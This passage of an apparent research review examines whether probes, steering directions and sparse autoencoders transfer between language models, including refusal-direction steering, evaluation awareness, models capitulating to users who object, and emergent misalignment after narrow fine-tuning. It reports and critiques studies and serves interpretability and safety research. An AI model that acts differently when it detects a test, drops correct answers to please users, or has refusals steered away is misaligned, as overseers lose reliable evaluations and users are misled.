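*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general reason to expect such maps to exist. The hypothesis is that if two models have the same tokenizer and training data, then for some layer in each, a single linear map with an offset approximately turns the source model's vectors into the target's, on any text with the same coverage as the training data.

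The argument assumes that the data determine a universal set of features, and that each model stores a compressed version of the same feature space. If u is the full description of an input, and P_S and P_T are the source and target models' compressions, then the models' vectors are h_S = P_S u and h_T = P_T u, ignoring offsets. Recovering u from h_S and compressing it with P_T gives the linear map from h_S to h_T. However, a narrow model's vector usually can't fully determine u. The map can be exact only if the source's vector keeps everything that the target's vector depends on, which is a strong assumption when the source is the smaller model.

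Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, fitting their maps to text from the Pile and adding chat data for the instruct models. Refusal directions mapped from one model to the other had about the same effect as that model's own, although the test averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On most of the multiple-choice tasks, steering the 9B model with directions from the 2B model changed its answers in much the same way as its own directions did.

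Another result is much weaker evidence than it looks. A linear map fitted between the feature directions of two sparse autoencoders, one for each model, had a smaller error than with random tables. The target table has 16,384 feature directions. If each has length one, as is usual, the table's overall size is √16,384 = 128, and the reported error of about 114 means that the map explains 1 − (114/128)², or 21 per cent, of the variation. A regression with 3,584 predictors would explain about 22 per cent of the variation in 16,384 unrelated rows by chance. A result close to chance is unsurprising, since the order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary and the rows were not matched first.

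The steering results support the hypothesis for one pair of models, but they can't show whether shared training data is necessary. Both models come from a family trained on much of the same data, and the study did not include a pair without that overlap.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, studied three pairs of models, with both models in a pair from the same family. (The study of induction heads and training text was by a different Chen.) They fitted maps in both directions between the two models at once, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They tested the maps by stitching the small model's early layers to the large model's later ones.

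For GPT-2 small and medium, the combined network had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 but higher than the medium model's 2.77. In the other pairs, it did worse than the small model alone. Its loss was 3.99 for Pythia 70M and 160M, compared with 3.60 for the 70M model, and 3.28 for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model. A map can therefore lose a good deal of information even when it keeps enough for prediction.

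### Starting an autoencoder from a smaller one

Chen and colleagues also carried whole sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder for the small model can process the large model's states if one map brings each state down to the small model's space and another brings the result back up. Suppose the maps are h_S = Dh_T + d and h_T = Uh_S + u, and the autoencoder has the weights and offsets W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ defined earlier. Because both maps are linear apart from their offsets, the three steps combine into a single autoencoder for the large model:

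W₁′ = W₁D, b₁′ = W₁d + b₁,

W₂′ = UW₂, b₂′ = Ub₂ + u.

The transferred autoencoder works better than a random one but much worse than one trained on the large model. One reason it does worse is that its features all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's activations. From Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, for example, it can detect and write to at most 512 independent directions in the larger model's 768-dimensional space.

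A transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for further training. For Pythia 160M, an autoencoder that started from the 70M model's features explained around 90 per cent of the variance after 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation used to fit the maps but assumes that the small model's autoencoder already exists. With small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than the transfer saved.

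This shortcut makes it harder to compare features across model sizes. Features that started from the small model's autoencoder rotated less during training than features that started at random. An autoencoder's features depend on its starting weights, so the large model's autoencoder may reproduce the small model's features partly because it started with them. Starting the two autoencoders independently gives a fairer test of whether the models share features.

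### Which features transfer badly

To find out which features transfer between models, Chen and colleagues divided GPT-2's features into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model change the content of sentences while keeping their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They counted a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic if it was active in only some.

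Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, which would fit the account that small models lack the rarer features. But the study measured transfer by correlation, and the automatic rewriting made the classification noisy.

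Steering Gemma models to answer in another language gave a similar split. Carried directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Rare languages are probably harder for a small model to learn. They are also rare in the general web text the researchers used to fit the map, so the map may carry their directions over badly even if both models represent those languages well. Refitting the map with more text in the rare languages would help separate these explanations.

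### A test across five families

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to vary the map's data. It covers 11 instruct models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Using each model as a source for every other gives 110 ordered pairs.

They transferred three kinds of tool between models. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average states for harmful and harmless instructions, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction scores possible answers to a question. They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The sentiment probe separates positive from negative film reviews.

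For each pair, they first fitted a map to 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. They then added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is used on: 512 instructions for refusal, answer candidates for correctness, or reviews for sentiment. Other maps used similar prompts from different datasets, or only GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. The main results are averages over five seeds.

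| Data used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematical word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

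The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 per cent accuracy, so the carried probes matched them once the map's training data included some reviews. The refusal average covers 100 pairs, because Mistral 7B refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target. Armstrong and colleagues tested how far carried directions reduced refusal and found 71 per cent recovery with ordinary questions and 82 per cent with task prompts.

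For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions was enough to raise average recovery to 102 per cent of the native effect. Of 500 runs, 97 per cent recovered at least 80 per cent of the effect, though the weakest recovered 44 per cent.

When the map included task prompts, model family and size made almost no difference to how well the refusal direction transferred. Recovery was 102 per cent both within and across families, and its correlation with the size gap between models was 0.05. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B recovered 101 per cent of the effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 per cent. Family and size also made almost no difference on TruthfulQA.

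On ARC, by contrast, the two smallest sources, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, gave recoveries from −25 to 89 per cent across targets, while every larger source gave at least 86 per cent. The likely reason is that the two small models had little to transfer. Their own correctness directions were hardly better on ARC than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, and in the smallest model the direction was slightly worse.

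Transferring a refusal direction saves no labelling, because the target model's own direction, built from the same 32 prompts, recovered 97 per cent of the standard effect. Transferring the correctness and sentiment tools is more useful in practice, because the main direction of variation in the target's states, which can be found without labels, failed on ARC and gave a sentiment probe 22 percentage points less accurate than the native one.

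### Coverage

A short derivation shows why the map's data matter so much. Consider one direction in the source, and suppose that the target's value y along a corresponding direction is always k times the source's value x. With centred data, ridge regression chooses the number w that minimises

Σ(y − wx)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = k · s/(s + λ), where s = Σx².

Here s measures how much the prompts used to fit the map vary along this direction. If s is much larger than the penalty λ, w is close to the true value k. If the prompts do not vary along the direction at all, s and w are both zero, and the map transfers nothing along it even though the models correspond perfectly.

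The same holds in many dimensions, once the source's space is divided into the perpendicular directions along which the map's data vary independently. If the tool has component tᵢ along direction i, the map in effect multiplies that component by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) before translating it. Armstrong and colleagues define coverage as the length of the shrunken tool divided by the length of the original:

c = √Σ[tᵢsᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)]² / √Σtᵢ².

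If a tool has components (3, 4), the data strengths are 99 and 1, and the penalty is 1, the first component shrinks to 3 × 99/100 = 2.97 and the second to 4 × 1/2 = 2. The shrunken tool has length √(2.97² + 2²) = 3.58 and the original has length 5, so coverage is 3.58/5 = 0.72. If added prompts raise the second strength to 99, the shrunken tool becomes (2.97, 3.96) and coverage rises to 0.99.

Coverage also limits how far the carried tool can point in the wrong direction. If the models correspond linearly apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried and native tools satisfies

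sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²).

The number κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large when the true correspondence shrinks this tool much more than it shrinks some other direction. If the correspondence is only a rotation, κ is 1, and a coverage of 0.72 allows an angle of up to 44 degrees. The actual angle in the example is about 19 degrees, because (2.97, 2) still points roughly the same way as (3, 4), and the angle is zero after the extra prompts.

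Low coverage therefore suggests that transfer may fail but does not prove that it will. If both strengths in the example were 1, coverage would be only 0.5, but both components would shrink equally and the tool would keep its direction.

In the experiments, coverage predicted well which maps would work. Across thousands of runs, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, so they matched the ARC tool's topic, but they still gave poor coverage for it because the tool reads a question followed by a possible answer and the map was trained on questions alone.

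Coverage was much worse at predicting which models would transfer well. With the map fitted to ordinary questions, the correlation between coverage and recovery across refusal pairs was −0.05. Coverage scores also can't be compared between tools, since that map recovered 77 per cent for TruthfulQA with a coverage of 0.64 but only 54 per cent for refusal with a coverage of 0.88. Coverage mostly explains differences between maps, but the question about training data is about differences between models.

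### How a map can rebuild the target's tool

Armstrong and colleagues take the success of refusal transfer as evidence that different models have corresponding refusal mechanisms. The 102 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a map trained on harmful and harmless prompts can construct much of the target model's refusal direction on its own.

As an extreme case, suppose the source model is replaced with a single number, 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and a map is fitted from this number to the target's states. The slope of an ordinary regression on this number is the difference between the two groups' averages, which is how the researchers define the target's refusal direction. A ridge penalty shortens this direction without turning it. The carried direction would therefore recover about 100 per cent of the native effect, even though the source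 has no internal structure.

A real source model does not receive these labels, but its states separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the regression can use that separation in the same way. A table of word counts might also separate them well enough. The random controls do not test this possibility, because a random direction contains no information about harm. A better control would replace the source model with word counts or an untrained network.

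This would also explain why family and size had so little effect on refusal once the map's training data included task prompts, and why the smallest models were poor sources for ARC. A source has to distinguish the two groups, and the smallest models could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The map fitted to ordinary questions provides better evidence of shared structure, because it was tested on harmful instructions, which it had not been fitted to. Its recovery was 54 per cent (uncertainty interval 37 to 70), well above the random controls. For refusal, recovery averaged 58 per cent within model families and 53 per cent across them. The corresponding averages were 78 and 77 per cent for TruthfulQA, and 45 and 11 per cent for ARC, where the intervals were very wide. Family therefore seems to matter little for the refusal and TruthfulQA tools, though a moderate effect is still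 possible.

### Weaker results across families

Other studies found less complete transfer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model of roughly similar size. They fitted the maps between models only to neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native probe's performance above chance, while transferred steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the native direction's effect.

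Coverage plausibly explains part of this loss. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in the target's states on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about the two concepts. Probes also look more portable than they are, because the native probes scored close to the maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the native separation between the two classes.

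Steering may also be harder to transfer between models than detection, because a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily change it well. Sadeghi and Becker found that even within one model, the best direction for detecting truthfulness had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the simple difference between true and false answers.

The fitting method matters too. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that, with its own method, steering from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model transferred much better to larger Llama models than to Qwen models. A rival method did well on one of the Qwen models.

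In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) gave every model the same anchor prompts and described each new text by the angles between its state and the anchors' states. A text then has one number per anchor in every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be used on another's without fitting a map between the models.

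In their safety-monitoring test, a probe predicted whether a separate classifier would label a model's response unsafe. The test used the same ranking measure as Vicidomini's truth probes, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. Probes carried from one model to another averaged 84.9 per cent when both models came from the same named family and 80.8 per cent otherwise. Matching the models by size made no difference.

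Poor coverage probably doesn't explain this gap, because the anchors came from the same datasets as the test prompts, both within and across families. The method may matter more, since a fitted map can correct for one model stretching some directions more than another, but this uneven stretching changes angles. Armstrong and colleagues also found that models from the same family had more similar layouts, with an RSA of 0.71 compared with 0.53 across families. Using angles would preserve this family advantage, while a fitted map could remove much of it.

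The family gap of 4.1 points is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1.6. Only two pairs among the six models belonged to the same family, each tested in both directions. The models in one pair, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, share an ancestor through pruning. The gap could come from inherited weights, similar data or the peculiarities of a few models.

When the monitored text also came from a new dataset, coverage explained only part of the loss. Transfer was worse in the direction where new texts lay further from the anchors. But replacing half the anchors with prompts from the new dataset did not reliably help, and lowered one average from 75.0 to 70.4.

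Transfer also depends on the models and the task. When predicting correct answers to general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 96.0 scored by a probe trained on the larger model itself. In mathematics, however, probes trained on other models scored only 52.4 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 78.7, so the information was present but the transferred probes failed to detect it. The cause is unclear because GPT-OSS differs from the source models in both architecture and training.

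### The map's data and the models' data

The text used to fit a map can be a few dozen prompts chosen after both models have finished training. The models' own training data, billions or trillions of tokens, shaped their internal states. Armstrong and colleagues varied the fitting text but not the training data. Their finding that transfer depends on data therefore applies only to the fitting text, and it is not evidence for or against the claim that transfer depends on provenance.

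In their derivation, the models' training data can affect whether a linear correspondence exists and how large κ is. If one model learned a distinction that the other did not, fitting the map on more prompts cannot supply it. The political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found only in Llama or only in Qwen may be an example, because their directions had almost no effect when translated into the other model.

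The tested models come from different developers but, as in other comparisons across families, they probably share much of their web text. High recovery therefore shows that these tools can transfer without a common developer or ancestor, but not that training data are irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues' tool test on their English and German models avoids this overlap, but those models were the same size and the test covered only simple facts.

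The four-model experiment could separate the effects. A researcher would transfer a sentiment probe from small A and from small B to large A, fitting both maps to the same prompts. A refusal direction would be unsuitable because base models do not refuse reliably. Transferring the probe from a second run of large A would provide the seed ceiling. At least one map should be fitted without reviews, because a map fitted to reviews could rebuild the probe and hide a real difference between the corpora.

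Sentiment appears in almost any large corpus, so a tool for something rarer would be a harder test. Such a test could use the DataDecide models trained on Dolma with and without code, and a probe that distinguishes two programming languages. If the probe transferred well from the small model trained on code but poorly from the one trained without it, even with plenty of code in the data used to fit the map, the difference would come from what the models had learned and not from gaps in the map's data.

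## Safety-relevant structure at different sizes

Sentiment and programming languages are convenient for testing whether tools transfer, but safety researchers care more about concepts such as falsehood, harmful intent or a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Some of these seem to transfer well. Translated refusal directions work across a wide range of sizes, and different models arrange emotions and kinds of truth in similar ways. Other concepts change as models grow. A probe may detect a concept at every size, at every size but in different layers, or only above a certain size. If a probe fails in a small model, the concept may be missing, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it.

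### Concepts that probes can read at every size

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families. The six tasks included judging whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, and whether a document given to an AI agent hides a harmful request. For each task, they created as many as a million labelled examples, in pairs that differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, a true statement about which armed service someone joined is paired with a false one that names a different service.

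They scored each probe with the same ranking measure as Vicidomini's truth probes, on which guessing scores 0.5, and defined its error E as one minus that score. With a million labels, the error on the truth task fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 in the largest, with 72 billion. It roughly followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Every doubling of size therefore lowers the error by about 14 per cent. The other tasks and families followed the same kind of curve with different constants. On the truth task, a doubling lowered the error by 24 per cent in Qwen 3.5 but by only 7 per cent in Ministral 3.

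Small models also needed many more labels. With D labels, the error in Qwen 2.5 was approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + [0.5 − E(N)] × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N).

An apparent threshold in model size can result from the number of labels. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labels and treats a concept as present if the probe scores at least 0.70. The formula gives a score of 0.56 for the 0.5B model, 0.68 for the 7B model and 0.72 for the 14B model, so the researcher would conclude that a representation of truth emerges between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The formula is typically off by about 0.03, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. With a million labels, the formula gives 0.82 even for the 0.5B model.

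The truth signal was also in a similar place across the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, with the best layer for probing between 64 and 80 per cent of the way through the model. A researcher can therefore learn from a small model that a truth probe will work on a larger one, and roughly which layer to put it in.

The evidence on training data is indirect. Wu and Wei fitted curves to the smaller models in each family, and these curves predicted the error of the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. However, they had to fit the constants separately for each family. Families differ in their data, architecture and training procedure, and any of these could explain why probes improve faster in some families than in others.

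### Evaluation awareness and the layer where it is readable

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test, which would make safety evaluations unreliable. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size, but left the Qwen models out of its main analysis. Those models did not follow the trend, and their best probes were in unusually late layers.

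Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked at more sizes within each family. Manek used 203 artificial pairs of prompts, each with one test prompt and one real-use prompt, and computed a direction at every layer as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds. Manek then measured how well these directions separated 200 test prompts from 200 real-use prompts in an existing benchmark, and also asked each model directly which kind each prompt was.

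| Model | Best layer, as share of depth | Probe score at that layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.660 | 61% |
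| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.586 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.873 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.694 | 52% |

In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer was near the end of the smaller models but much earlier in the largest ones. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, whose best layer was a third of the way through. The two Llama models both peaked in the middle, but they are too close in size to show whether the peak would shift in larger ones. Probe scores did not rise steadily with size in any family, and in Gemma they fell.

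The best layer for a probe in a small model can be a poor guide to the best layer in a larger one. For evaluation awareness, the best layer in Qwen 2.5 3B is 97 per cent of the way through, but in the 32B model it is the second of 64. A researcher who tried only layer 62 of the larger model, the same relative depth as in the 3B model, might get a poor score and conclude that the larger model is less aware of evaluations. That choice of layer would have seemed reasonable, since relative depth carries over for truth in the same family, and Jeong found emotions at nearly the same relative depth in two Llama models. Testing every layer of the larger model avoids the mistake, but it requires labelled examples and access to that model's activations. Manek tabulates only the best layers, so it is unclear how much worse a badly placed probe would score.

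Manek suggests that small models may rely on local cues that become separable only after much processing, while larger ones represent being tested as a property of the whole prompt. But the score of 0.754 at the first layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, where the probe did best, may simply come from differences in vocabulary between the two halves of the benchmark. Manek recorded the input to each layer before its attention step, so at the first layer the vector at each position encodes only its own token, and averaging over the prompt amounts to a weighted word count. The direction is also doubtful there, because Manek computed it from the answer token, such as "A" or "B", which at that point contains no information about the prompt.

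Such differences would be available at the first layer of small models too. The best layer can also move far when the scores barely change. Suppose a small model scores 0.75 at its first layer and 0.79 near the end, while a large one scores 0.75 and 0.74. The best layer moves from near the end of the network to the first layer, although neither score changes by more than 0.05. Publishing each model's score at every layer, and testing the probes on prompts with matched vocabulary, would show how much of the shift is real.

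Models in one family usually share much of their training data, so the Qwen and Gemma results suggest that a common origin does not determine where in a model a concept is easiest to read. Manek acknowledges that differences between the families could come from architecture, data or alignment training. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, but they cannot rule out that the models learned about AI testing from general online discussion. Training models of two sizes with and without such discussion in their data would test this directly.

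### Giving in to a user who objects

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user says it is wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction connected with this behaviour in five Qwen 2.5 models and three Llama models. They asked each model factual questions, then objected by simply doubting the answer, citing an authority, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think. They used five wordings of each kind of objection because their earlier study had used only one, so its findings might have depended on the exact wording. The earlier study had found that distress and simple doubt affected Llama 3.2 1B differently, but this difference disappeared with the new wordings.

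They fitted the direction only to questions where a model gave in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activation when it resisted from its average when it gave in, then averaged these differences across questions. This prevents the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. They tested it on held-out questions and decided in advance that a usable direction had to score at least 0.70 and clearly beat shuffled labels.

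No model below 7 billion parameters passed. In Qwen, the scores from the smallest model to the largest were 0.678, 0.632, 0.617, 0.778 and 0.720, with a jump between 3B and 7B. The smallest model's score is unreliable because only 17 questions were suitable. In Llama, the scores rose more gradually, from 0.569 at 1B to 0.655 at 3B and 0.710 at 8B.

Models of every size capitulated to objections. Qwen 2.5 1.5B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 31 per cent of cases, twice as often as the 14B model. Objections also led models to correct some wrong answers. The ratio of the rate at which right answers were spoiled to the rate at which wrong ones were corrected fell smoothly with size, from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest. A small model can therefore be useful for studying capitulation as a behaviour even when it is poorly suited to finding a direction that predicts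 it.

Aamir and Bin Adil treat the failures to find a direction as real absences, because in all eight models the same method perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one. That control is much easier than the main task, so it can't rule out a weak direction that the method would need more examples to find. They had at most 84 usable questions per model, and Wu and Wei's results suggest that small models need the most labels. Most of the small models also scored better than they did with shuffled labels, which points to a faint signal.

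The direction was removed from the activations at every layer to find out whether the models use it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned for wrong ones fell from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, a change of −4.8 percentage points with an uncertainty interval from −8.3 to −1.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change was +1.4 points, with an interval that excludes an effect as large as the 7B model's. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had failed the earlier test, the change was −2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1 that overlaps heavily with the 7B model's. The evidence that removal works in the larger Qwen model but not in the smaller one is therefore weak.

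The families also differed in how they represented the four kinds of objection. Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction for each kind and measured the cosine similarity between every pair. The lowest similarity in each Qwen model was between 0.67 and 0.87. In Llama it was 0.51 at 1B, 0.38 at 3B and 0.25 at 8B, so the larger Llama models represented the kinds of objection more distinctly. Qwen 7B and 14B gave in more often to simple doubt than to distress, while Llama 8B did the reverse.

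Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that capitulation depends substantially on training data or post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training is a plausible cause because it often rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. However, Qwen and Llama also differ in tokenizer and architecture, and the study did not vary any of these factors separately. The results show that size is not the only cause, but they do not identify the others.

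They also warn that the three Llama models are not independent, because the two smaller ones were pruned from the 8B model. The gradual rise in Llama might partly reflect what the smaller models inherited. Both still fell short of the threshold, though the 3B model was not far below the 8B model. The Qwen models were pretrained separately at each size, so their jump is better evidence about the effect of size, but there was only one training run per size.

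### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also create an undesirable tendency and check whether it forms in models of every size. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model recommended violence in ordinary conversations. In 2025, Turner and colleagues built more convenient examples by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect across several model sizes and families.

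Whether there is a minimum size seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned under both random seeds. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, though the largest models account for most of it.

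With reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Part of the contrast may come from the test, because sentences about harm and safety are close in meaning to dangerous medical advice. But Schreiber and Goldstein also cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which a single model, Qwen3 32B, gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after medical fine-tuning and never after fine-tuning on insecure code.

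Other studies have found the effect in much smaller models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the fine-tuning data, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and found no clear relationship between model size and these behaviours. They used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so they could have missed a modest trend.

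Small models may also need longer to become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein gave every model one pass through the data, and those that became misaligned after training on insecure code had usually learned to write such code well before their other behaviour changed. A model that learns more slowly might not have reached that change in one pass. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Gemma needed three passes, while Qwen and Llama needed only one. To search fairly for a minimum size, researchers would therefore train each model until it had learned the narrow task equally well, and then continue for a while.

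### The internal direction of emergent misalignment

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shared nearly the same direction for misalignment, mostly with cosines above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that this holds only when the datasets have a similar format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the directions produced by medical content and by the same content rewritten as code had a cosine of 0.46.

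The difference also affected behaviour. After fine-tuning on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction from the version fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. Both versions came from the same original model, so size, architecture and original training data cannot explain the mismatch. The result is strong evidence that fine-tuning data can determine whether a direction transfers, although the models in this study all had between 14 and 32 billion parameters. (These experiments are by a different Li from the study of overlapping training sets.)

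Syed studied smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. After the same fine-tuning on insecure code, each had a direction that distinguished its activations from those of the original model. Subtracting that direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions translated from another family reduced the number by up to 46, but random directions of the same length had comparable effects, so the successful transfers do not show that the models share a direction. Syed's measure also counts code in answers to ordinary questions, a side effect of the training that is not necessarily harmful.

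Broader categories of features may be more consistent across models than exact directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on four models and found that in all four, misalignment strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions. Some other internal signs have been harder to reproduce. Turner and colleagues saw a sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights as misalignment appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment in Qwen 2.5 14B but found that similar changes in the weights did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

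Much less is known about the effect of the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that had seen different text about AI during pretraining. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets, and no pretraining mixture was consistently more protective than the others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find an effect in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. When more of its pretraining data followed the pattern labelled as misaligned, later misalignment on a difficult task spread more widely. They considered the same experiment with natural language too expensive. Neither study varied the pretraining data at several model sizes, so it is unknown whether the corpus changes the size at which emergent misalignment appears.

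### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often use deliberately misaligned small models to develop methods for detecting misalignment in larger ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) identified a hazard in this practice by examining 33 narrowly fine-tuned models based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, others gave bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

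The study ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the middle layer. It then averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. A simplified calculation shows why this is so revealing. Suppose the difference for a text x is

δ(x) = b + v(x),

where b is a constant shift and v(x) varies from text to text and averages zero. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the varying part to about a hundredth of its typical size but leaves b unchanged. A constant shift only 5 per cent as large as the varying part would then be five times as large as what remains of it.

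In these models, the constant shift encoded the subject of the fine-tuning. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, translating the average difference into tokens gave words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding this average difference to the model's activations made it write about investing when asked for an unrelated joke. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

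The traces seem to come from training on examples that all have something in common. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

A detection method can therefore succeed on a narrowly trained model for the wrong reason. Suppose an auditor develops a detector on a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on risky financial advice, and the detector responds to the constant finance signal. A larger model that became misaligned during broad training would have no such single-subject signal, so the detector might miss it. The auditor could blame the difference in size, but the detector might also fail on a broadly trained 7-billion-parameter model, because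 the difference in training data would limit transfer even if size had no effect. The study did not test detectors on a broadly trained misaligned model, so this failure is a reasonable prediction, not an observed result.

An auditor can use small models to test whether a detector responds to bad behavior or only to narrow training. The auditor would train one model only on the bad examples, a second on the same examples mixed with ordinary text, and a third on good financial advice. A useful detector should flag the first two, provided both behave badly, but not the third. Syed ran a similar control, fine-tuning a Qwen model on secure code, and reported that its activations did not differ measurably from the original's along the resulting direction. That result needs repeating, because we would normally expect narrow training on harmless code to leave a trace too.

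## What a small proxy can and cannot show

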